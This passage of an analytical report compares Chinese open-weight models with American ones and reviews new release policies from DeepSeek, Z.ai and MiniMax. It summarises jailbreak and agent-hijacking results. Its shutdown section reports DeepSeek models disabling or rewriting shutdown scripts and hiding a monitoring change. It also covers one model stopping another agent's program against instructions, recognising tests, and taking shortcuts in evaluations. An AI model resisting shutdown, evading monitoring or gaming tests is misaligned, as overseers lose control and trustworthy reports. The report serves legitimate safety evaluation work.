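CAISI then converted each model's ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek's model means it had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier.

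DeepSeek's own results had suggested a delay of only two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained a model on those questions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, showed the same pattern. On a well-known public test of software repairs, it scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private test, which requires a model to rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 60%. The general ability scores in Shanghai AI Laboratory's report should therefore be read with caution, because they come from widely used benchmarks.

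CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It was closer to the frontier in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February. AISI, the British institute, reached the same estimate for hacking with different tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others for specialists with ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task.

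The institute also used a much longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Open models did relatively worse on this test than on the short tasks.

| Open model | Tester | What the tester measured | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
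| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Long network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
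| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Most of the spread in the table comes from differences in what the testers measured, since the two institutes agree closely when they measure similar things. The British testers treat the network result as weaker evidence because they have fewer tests of that kind. They also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or just loses track of a long task. If it loses track, better software around the model might be enough to get it further.

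The British institute had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. It warns that the trend may not continue, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026 that open models had not yet matched.

### Kimi K3 and the value of repeated attempts

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the model's weights came out. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

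An attacker who can make many attempts will care more about that one success than about the average. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The simulation was easier than a real target, though, because it had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route through the network. A real company might notice a failed attempt and block later ones.

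K3 did less well at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved full control, meaning the ability to run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On the whole test, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier report, so the set-up can shift scores by a few points, but K3's 8-point lead is larger than that.

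In July 2025, none of the 18 models Shanghai AI Laboratory tested crossed its yellow line for cyberattacks. A year later, K3, an open model, could at least occasionally attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own. The tests differ, so K3's success does not prove that it would cross the laboratory's line, but the 2025 result is no longer a good guide to the hacking abilities of models people can download.

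### Why the findings on safeguards differ

DeepSeek's models look quite safe in the Beijing institute's ranking but very unsafe in CAISI's first evaluation of them, from September 2025. In that evaluation, DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when testers used public jailbreaks, while American models complied with 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also said DeepSeek lagged in security.

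Differences between the tests could explain this. CAISI tested R1 and V3.1, while the Beijing ranking included the later V3.2. The Beijing ranking also combined results across many categories, including ones where almost every model did well, whereas the American percentages cover harmful requests made using jailbreaks. A model could rank well across 20 categories and still comply with a harmful request when a good jailbreak is used. The American figures are more relevant to deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

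In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the Chinese model's weights on its own servers without extra guardrails, as a person who downloaded them might. When it measured safeguards, it tested the closed American models with their public guardrails on. This is a fair comparison of what a user can get from each, but not of how well Chinese and American companies train their models to refuse, because the American results include filters outside the model. CAISI switched the American guardrails off when it compared maximum hacking ability.

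The GLM-5.2 results also show that refusals depend heavily on the form of the request. Z.ai's model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten practical exploit-building tasks that stated no criminal purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the British testers' tasks only occasionally, so they asked again. A benchmark made up of openly malicious questions will miss this weakness. Tong and colleagues describe the same problem when they criticise models for reacting to forbidden words rather than to intentions.

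GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. People who run the model benefit from this protection and have no reason to remove it, so it is likely to survive open release better than refusals do.

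The Chinese and American findings on biology are both worrying, but neither shows how much help a model would give. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so confident wrong answers could make a model look more dangerous than it is. The British tests of Chinese open models covered only hacking.

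The British and American tests of Chinese open models also include no results on persuasion or self-replication to compare with the Chinese results. These findings still depend largely on Chinese testers, who cover more kinds of risk but often use shorter tasks.

Tampering is the largest gap in the government tests. CAISI says it tested no model with its refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Removing refusals may make only a modest difference for hacking, because the models hardly refused anyway, although further training could still improve their skills. In biology, GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, so removing those refusals could reveal considerably more.

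## What did two outside tests of DeepSeek models find?

The comparisons of many models contain few results on whether a model lets people switch it off. Two Beijing organisations tested DeepSeek models for this in autumn 2026, and both found conditions in which the model interfered with its own shutdown about four times in ten. Fangcun AI published its findings on V4.1 Flash-1017 in October, and Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro 0813 on 25 November. Eight days later, DeepSeek announced plans to restrict public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026).

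The two organisations tested different models, though their results look alike. Fangcun AI changed what it told the model, while Concordia AI switched guardrails on and off.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Release date | 17 October 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
| Scope | 34 evaluations of the model's behaviour as an agent | Five areas of severe risk, and resistance to attack |
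| Access | DeepSeek's public API | An API |
| Money from DeepSeek | None | A fee, fixed in advance |
| Higher rate of interference with shutdown | 39%, after a warning | 40%, without guardrails |
| Lower rate | 2%, after an instruction to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |

### Fangcun AI and the unfinished task

Fangcun AI wanted to know whether V4.1 Flash-1017 would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The model was a good choice to test because it was the most-used on the OpenRouter marketplace in the week after its release, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Blanco (2026) writes in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog, that the report is 87 pages long and that Fangcun AI designed five of the 34 evaluations itself.

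In the shutdown test, the model answered math questions on a simulated computer, where it could also edit the program that would end its session. When it received only a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the program in 39% of tests. When Fangcun AI explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

Blanco thinks the model was interpreting its orders rather than disobeying them. If nobody has clearly told it to stop, an unfinished task makes it more likely to carry on. Fangcun AI's researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This description seems right, and it suggests the simple precaution of putting the instruction to stop in writing. That precaution is incomplete, though. If the 2% rate carried over to normal use, about 20 of every thousand agents would be expected to interfere with being shut down.

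Reuters reported that during one long task, the model also stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun AI had told it not to interfere with that program. Blanco describes another case in which the model changed a setting to get around monitoring and later changed it back, so a tester who inspected only the computer's final state would have found nothing wrong.

Fangcun AI still judged the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Blanco adds that the model's results came close to those of some leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The shutdown figure is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek's model behaves unusually badly.

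### Concordia AI's five risk areas

Concordia AI's test was broader, covering both what V4 Pro could help people do and how it behaved. For comparison, it also tested the April version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese open models (Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and one closed American model, GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models in all five areas.

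The main misuse concerns were hacking and biology. V4 Pro can help a user find and exploit software flaws, which lowers the skill needed to break into a system, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia AI thinks it may reduce the knowledge people need to work out why a laboratory experiment failed or to interpret DNA and protein sequences, skills that are also useful in ordinary research. The benchmarks are written tests rather than uplift studies, so the scores don't measure how much further a novice would get in a real laboratory with the model's help.

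The model knows a lot of chemistry, but others in the comparison did better at advanced reasoning and knew more about hazardous compounds.

V4 Pro was worse than its April predecessor at covertly manipulating people, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models.

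On loss of control, Concordia AI found limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a simulated workplace, where a script would switch the model off once it had finished a task. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case without guardrails, it replaced the shutdown with a message saying it had suppressed the shutdown, then kept working.

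### How much the guardrails recovered

Concordia AI also attacked the model with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker revises each attempt in response to the last refusal. Safety scores, which run from 0 to 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia AI's public summary doesn't match each area's loss to its gain, but the ranges show that guardrails didn't fully repair the damage in every area. The area that gained only 18.2 points had lost about 40 or more, so it must have remained at least about 20 points below its score before the attack. Users whose provider runs guardrails get this partial protection, but people who download the weights get none of it unless they add guardrails themselves.

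With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. Most of the favorable results for the August version therefore apply to a hosted service. FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test* of V4 Pro also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle, and noted that a bypass that works on published weights keeps working indefinitely.

### How many cases?

The published accounts of both tests give percentages for shutdown without the number of cases behind them. Faisal notes that Concordia AI's public summary also omits the prompts and the model's permissions. Reuters reported Fangcun AI's results in the same form. Blanco gives Fangcun AI's lower figure as 2.56%, which requires at least 39 cases, so Fangcun AI probably ran at least that many under the explicit instruction.

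The number of test cases matters more for some conclusions than for others. Suppose Concordia AI had run 50 cases with guardrails and 50 without. The model would have rewritten the script in six cases with guardrails and 20 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The 40% figure would be much less certain, with a plausible range (a 95% confidence interval) of about 28% to 54%. With 500 cases in each group, the range would shrink to about 36% to 44%. So the finding that guardrails help is fairly reliable unless the test was very small, but 40% is only an estimate, and the one-point difference from Fangcun AI's 39% is too small to interpret.

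The phrase "relevant cases" also needs a definition. If Concordia AI excluded runs in which the model never noticed the shutdown script, the 40% figure would apply only to runs in which it did, and the share of all runs would be lower.

### When the model suspects a test

Both organisations warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. V4 Pro seemed to do so especially often in the shutdown test, where Faisal reports signs of this awareness in 80% of the runs without guardrails. The model resisted shutdown by rewriting the script in 40% of runs. If the two percentages refer to the same runs, at least half of the runs in which it resisted also showed signs of this awareness.

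Concordia AI's results don't show whether suspecting a test made the model more or less likely to resist. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, 40% would be an underestimate. The figure would be too high if the model instead treated an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle, in which the script is an obstacle and no real person needs the off switch. Comparing the rate of resistance in runs with and without signs of suspicion would help, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

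Testers can't easily stop a model from suspecting a test by making their scenarios look more innocent. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 255 of 660 hazardous episodes and 204 of 660 harmless ones. Across groups of hazardous episodes, the rate ranged from 9% to 61%. These counts would miss any suspicion the model acted on without writing it down.

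Concordia AI found that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. It audited its logs for these shortcuts, which make a model look more capable than it is, and for refusals to attempt dangerous tasks, which make it look less capable. It also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Concordia AI found few outright shortcuts but thought the tendency needed watching.

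### Testing a model through an API

Both organisations used black-box access, meaning they sent requests to the model and saw its responses without examining its weights or internal activity. This is an odd limitation for an open-weight model, since anyone with the hardware can have the weights.

An API customer can't be sure which model is answering. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that DeepSeek silently redirected requests for V4 Flash to a newer model in September 2026. The research team discovered this in the middle of its experiments and kept its later measurements separate for that reason. DeepSeek also began sending requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash that month, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A tester who requested V4 Pro through the public API after the change would have tested a different model.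 Concordia AI may well have avoided this through its arrangement with DeepSeek, but its summary gives no test dates.

A similar question applies to Fangcun AI, which ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, although DeepSeek released the 1017 version only on 17 October. Perhaps the earlier runs covered older models for comparison. A tester who works from a downloaded file doesn't have to guess which version it is.

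Because of the change to DeepSeek's API, Concordia AI was also reporting on a model that DeepSeek had already replaced in its own service. The findings still apply to the copies of V4 Pro 0813 on other people's machines, whereas they would be mostly historical if the model were closed.

The larger drawback is that neither organisation reported tampering with its model. Testing with the guardrails switched off shows what an ordinary downloader gets, but not what an attacker could produce by training the weights further. The framework by Tse and colleagues calls for tampering tests before any release it covers. Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng worked on both the framework and the assessment of V4 Pro, so Concordia AI's test fell short of a standard that its own staff published in the same month.

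Black-box tests did allow a comparison with closed models, which was part of the purpose. Concordia AI could give the same tests to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights OpenAI doesn't share.

### What DeepSeek's money could affect

DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say over the findings. It did not respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked about the work, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. The publication of the 40% figure is some evidence that DeepSeek could not veto findings, since it would probably have removed that one first. Fangcun AI, which took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, found a similar weakness in a different model.

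A client that is barred from interfering with the findings can still influence a test by choosing which model to submit, how much access to give and when to ask. Timing mattered most in this case, because Concordia AI's report appeared more than three months after DeepSeek had published the weights. That was too late to delay the release, though the report could inform the next one. Tencent did better in November, when it had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release.

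The choice of tests can also bias any commissioned study, because an evaluator who hopes for more work could drop tests that embarrass the client. There is no sign that Concordia AI did this. It could reduce the suspicion by publishing its list of tests in advance, which would be a stronger form of the precaution CAISI took with DeepSeek V4.

Payment also affects which companies the public learns about. 范 (2026) writes in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that most earlier commissions of this kind came from American firms. DeepSeek deserves some credit for joining them, but a developer that expects bad results can choose not to hire a tester. Tests that nobody commissioned, like Fangcun AI's, are the main remedy.

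Those tests aren't free of competing interests either. Fangcun AI took no money from DeepSeek, but within weeks of publishing its criticism of DeepSeek's model, it worked on a model from Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor. A small organisation also gains attention by reporting an alarming number. None of this shows that Fangcun AI's results are wrong, but a tester the developer didn't pay isn't necessarily independent. Case counts and test materials would help readers of both reports more than assurances about money.

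### Does open release make shutdown resistance worse?

Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks because they saw "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes that risk worse than proprietary release does. Concordia AI's test seems to provide such evidence. If DeepSeek had kept V4 Pro closed and always run it behind guardrails, the relevant figure would be 12%. Because it published the weights, anyone can run the model without guardrails, and the figure for those users is 40%. The two documents appear to conflict, though the three people who worked on both may have finished the framework before the test results came in.

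One defence is that rewriting a script in a test falls far short of loss of control. The operator of a downloaded model can still cut the power unless the model copies itself elsewhere or hides what it is doing, and Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had little ability to do either. So the test measured only one part of loss of control, while the framework's claim covers all of it. This defence is good for V4 Pro but will be weaker for a more capable successor that behaves the same way, since its developer won't be able to recall that model either.

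Supporters of the framework could also say that the test compared guarded with unguarded use, which isn't the same as comparing closed with open models. A company can run a closed model with weak guardrails, and a hospital can add strong ones to a model it has downloaded. Open release lets each operator choose the guardrails, instead of one provider choosing for all its customers, and some operators will leave them off. Nobody knows how many do, so nobody can estimate the added danger from the difference between 40% and 12%.

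Fangcun AI's result supports this defence more than anything in Concordia AI's own report. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance from 39% to 2%, a larger fall than guardrails achieved in Concordia AI's test, though the models and set-ups differed. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write that instruction. The 39% came from DeepSeek's public API, and Reuters did not report whether guardrails like those in Concordia AI's test were active there. If they were, keeping a model on the developer's servers protects less against this behaviour than the 12% suggests.

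It is also unclear whether the guardrails made the model less inclined to touch the script or blocked some of its attempts. If they blocked attempts, the model was just as inclined to resist in both conditions, and open release exposed a fault that hosting had partly hidden. The remedy would then be better training before release, which would help users of both open and closed models.

The framework's claim holds if "loss of control" means the full event, but it is a weak reason for leaving the subject out of risk identification. Developers are unlikely to produce the missing evidence if loss of control isn't on their list of risks to examine. An experiment to gather that evidence would not be hard to design. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could run the same shutdown test on them with guardrails, without guardrails, and after hostile fine-tuning, each time with and without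 an instruction to allow shutdown. It could then publish the number of cases in each condition and how many of them showed signs that the model had detected a possible test.

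## Have Chinese developers changed how they release models?

A few Chinese developers became more cautious about releasing models in the second half of 2026. Z.ai let security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, DeepSeek wrote rules for which weights it will publish, and MiniMax held back some of its M4 model's abilities. All three still favour open release, and DeepSeek's rules apply only to future models. Before these changes, leading Chinese developers seldom published safety results for the models they released.

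### Nine results before launch

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main totals, and the two middle rows of this table are calculated from them by subtraction.

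| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Apparently some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it could match the result to a specific model. A score for a whole family of models, or a general description of a company's safety work, would not qualify. This rule is strict but sensible, since two versions of one model can differ a lot in safety, as the Beijing institute found with DeepSeek's V3.2.

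The count is less helpful because it treats every release alike. The nine companies averaged about 95 of the 857 releases each, so most must be small or specialised versions rather than flagships. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and then published twenty small variants without results would look careless. The total also covers nearly six years and combines open and closed models, so it doesn't show whether disclosure was improving by 2026 or whether open models did better or worse than closed ones.

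Counting only flagship models would probably give a higher percentage, but it would almost certainly still be low. Even if all nine results published in time were for flagships, the companies would have averaged one each in almost six years.

### Pledges and unpublished tests

DeepSeek, for example, published R1's weights in January 2025 but did not publish its safety tests of the model until September, with a paper in *Nature*. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, R1 would presumably be one of the 22 releases in the second row. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which records what the company has disclosed about its training data, also uses the *Nature* paper's supplement as a source.

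Companies may also test models without telling anyone. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, whose scope and timing remained unknown. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies keep such information confidential because the authorities are wary of AI threats and bad news could hurt market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that American developers publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money. Some of the 813 models released without published test results may therefore have been tested, but a hospital choosing which weights to download can't use results it can't see.

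At least five of SemiAnalysis's nine companies had promised to be more open. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledge organised by CAICT's industry alliance. Concordia AI names DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba and Baidu among them. The signatories agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, and make outside oversight easier. CAICT then asked them to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk.

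It is hard to say how far the companies broke this promise, because the pledge didn't specifically require a public result for each model and the SemiAnalysis totals don't separate releases before and after it. By those totals, the companies published at most nine safety results in time for a launch during the 21 months after the signing, and some of the nine may be older than the pledge.

The pledge also contained no rule for stopping a release, so a company could keep every promise in it and still publish the weights of a dangerous model. Concordia AI compared it with the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which three Chinese companies signed and which put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds.

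### Security partners first

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave vetted security partners access before publishing the weights, so they had a chance to fix flaws in their own software first. Early access doesn't remove dangerous abilities from the weights, though. Z.ai would have had to change the model before publishing it to do that, and Anthropic was still calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk in October.

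### DeepSeek's two approvals

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy sets conditions that depend on what each model can do. DeepSeek also restated its support for open weights. Some press reports described the policy as a plan to restrict flagship models, but it doesn't close them as a group.

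DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them almost without conditions. ChinaTechNews reports that each channel now needs separate approval, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website doesn't automatically qualify for download. According to 刘 (2026), in the Yicai business news article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company's reason is that publishing weights leaves it with less control and no server-side guardrails.

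The evaluation combines capability, propensity and safeguard tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A good propensity result is less reassuring for open weights than for a hosted service, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to behave badly.

DeepSeek must also test every model it is considering for open release without server-side guardrails, in all four risk areas. This is the policy's most useful requirement, because testing only the hosted product would have understated the resistance to shutdown that Concordia AI had just found in V4 Pro. But published accounts of the policy do not mention tests after hostile fine-tuning, which are necessary under the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai.

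### Three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It uses the comparison to place the new model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3.

| Tier | How the new model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
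| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the best open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | Carry out a red-line analysis, reduce the risks, consider releasing in phases, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | Show and record internally that the remaining risk is safely below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis assesses the safety margin, which is how far the model remains from a red line after the company has done what it can to reduce the risk. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, publish a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

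A model's tier depends on what other developers have released, while the red line is supposed to stay fixed. In L2 and L3, the comparison with other developers' models affects only how closely DeepSeek must examine the model. Whether DeepSeek releases the weights depends on the red line.

L1 is the weak point, because a model in this tier doesn't need a red-line analysis. If a rival publishes a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, every later DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at biology falls into L1, however dangerous it is. DeepSeek could argue that such a model adds little marginal risk, but it may be cheaper to run, easier to alter or better at explaining than the rival's model, which might also have disappeared from the main hosting sites.

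The comparison with closed models may err the other way, towards caution. If DeepSeek tests a rival's model through its API, with guardrails on, its own unguarded candidate could be placed in L3 with less underlying skill. The same candidate could be placed a whole tier lower if DeepSeek uses the higher scores that closed developers report with guardrails off.

### One model, three different tiers

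TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk area instead of using an overall ranking. The scores below, invented for a hypothetical model, illustrate why. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause that kind of harm.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
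|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 58 | 64 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 40 | 62 | L2 |
| Average | 56 | 53 | 70 | (would be L2) |

On average, the new model is far behind the closed one, and a single overall ranking would put it in L2, but it is slightly better than the closed model at manipulating people. Weights come as one file, so DeepSeek can't release the model's biology capabilities while withholding its ability to manipulate people. The L3 condition therefore applies to the whole release if the model reaches the closed frontier in any one area.

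DeepSeek could offer the model through its API, with separate approval for API release, and watch for accounts that run propaganda campaigns. To publish the weights, it would have to show that manipulation at this level is still well below the red line. Or it could retrain the model. If the manipulation score fell from 66 to 61, DeepSeek would need to meet the L2 conditions for manipulation, as it already must for cyberattacks and loss of control.

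DeepSeek could also wait. Suppose an American company launches a closed model that scores 72 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model would then drop to L2 without any change in its abilities. If another Chinese developer then published open weights that score 75 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's 71 would fall to L1 in that area. The rules would therefore delay open release of the most dangerous abilities until others had them, but would seldom prevent it permanently. A delay of some months can still help defenders, for the same reasons as a staged release.

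Real cases will be less clear-cut than this table. DeepSeek's policy, like the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. There is also no agreed test for something as broad as manipulation.

### The committee

A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve the release of any weights in L2 or L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed.

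The policy also requires safety evaluation teams to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to soften a test result. But the requirement doesn't extend to the committee that reads the results, which includes members from the product and model teams, and whose regular members all work for a company that benefits from releasing strong models.

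Outside experts might correct for this, but DeepSeek decides when to invite them. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is more demanding here, at least on paper, because it calls for third-party audits of the strongest open models.

### What MiniMax held back

MiniMax launched M4 on the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active for each token, and places it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. The technology outlet 爱范儿 had early access, and its *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) found that M4 matched leading foreign models at writing web interfaces. The article also reported that MiniMax would publish the weights a few weeks after the launch.

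Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax limited some capabilities in the general release and will offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions that meet its compliance rules. The article, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper.

MiniMax's own tests explain the caution. M4 broke peer-reviewed modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software in real use. It also combined several flaws to escape an isolated test environment, gain extra privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company then strengthened its defences.

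Ten days before the launch, MiniMax published papers and code for attacks that an internal model had helped to discover. This is compatible with the restrictions on M4. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) specifies that the attacks were on experimental schemes, which few people are likely to depend on yet. A company can also review a finished attack before deciding whether to publish it, which it can't do for new attacks that strangers produce with a released model.

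Ma's article doesn't explain how MiniMax made the restrictions, so it is unclear whether they will last. Server-side blocks and trained refusals would not last long after an open release, so MiniMax would have to keep the abilities out of the weights for the restrictions to hold.

Its training method might make that a little easier, because the company trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them into M4, and could in principle leave one out. But a general model that writes excellent code would probably still have considerable ability to break it. Once the weights are public, testers could fine-tune M4 on hacking tasks and see how quickly the missing abilities return.

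M4 will affect other developers too. If it is the strongest open model available in some risk area, DeepSeek must compare its next model with it. A strong M4 would put more of DeepSeek's models in L1, where the rules are lightest. DeepSeek would also have to decide whether to test M4 as MiniMax published it or after tampering.

### How much came from the safety institutions?

The clearest sign of influence is that DeepSeek's policy, according to ChinaTechNews, refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek chose this Chinese document, which was less than five months old, when it could have written its own categories or taken them from OpenAI or Anthropic.

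Other parts of the policy resemble the institutions' work without naming it. The comparison with the best open and closed models resembles the November framework's analysis of marginal risk, and the test without guardrails resembles Concordia AI's DeepSeek-funded assessment of V4 Pro. These similarities are weaker evidence of influence, since anyone who thinks carefully about open weights will notice that guardrails don't come with the weights. Stronger American companies had also used capability tiers for years.

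Concordia AI published its findings on V4 Pro only eight days before the policy came out. That is little time to write 12 pages of rules, get them approved and form a committee, so DeepSeek probably planned the assessment and the policy together and hired an outside tester while it was already drafting. In that case, the institutions would have influenced the content of the policy more than the decision to have one.

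DeepSeek tests for loss of control before it publishes weights, which goes further than the advice for open models. Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse. DeepSeek's policy here follows the general framework rather than the open-weight one.

For Z.ai, the order of events suggests that the company and outside experts influenced each other. GLM-5.3 came out in August and the open-weight framework in November, so the framework can't have caused the staged release it praises. The general framework's second version and the Shanghai workshop on open weights both date from July, so either could have influenced the release. But experts also wrote down some things a company had already done, which can make it look as if the company followed their advice.

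M4 shows the least connection to the safety institutions' work. MiniMax signed the commitments of December 2024, but these didn't include withholding capabilities, and Ma's account of the launch mentions no safety institution.

### European rules

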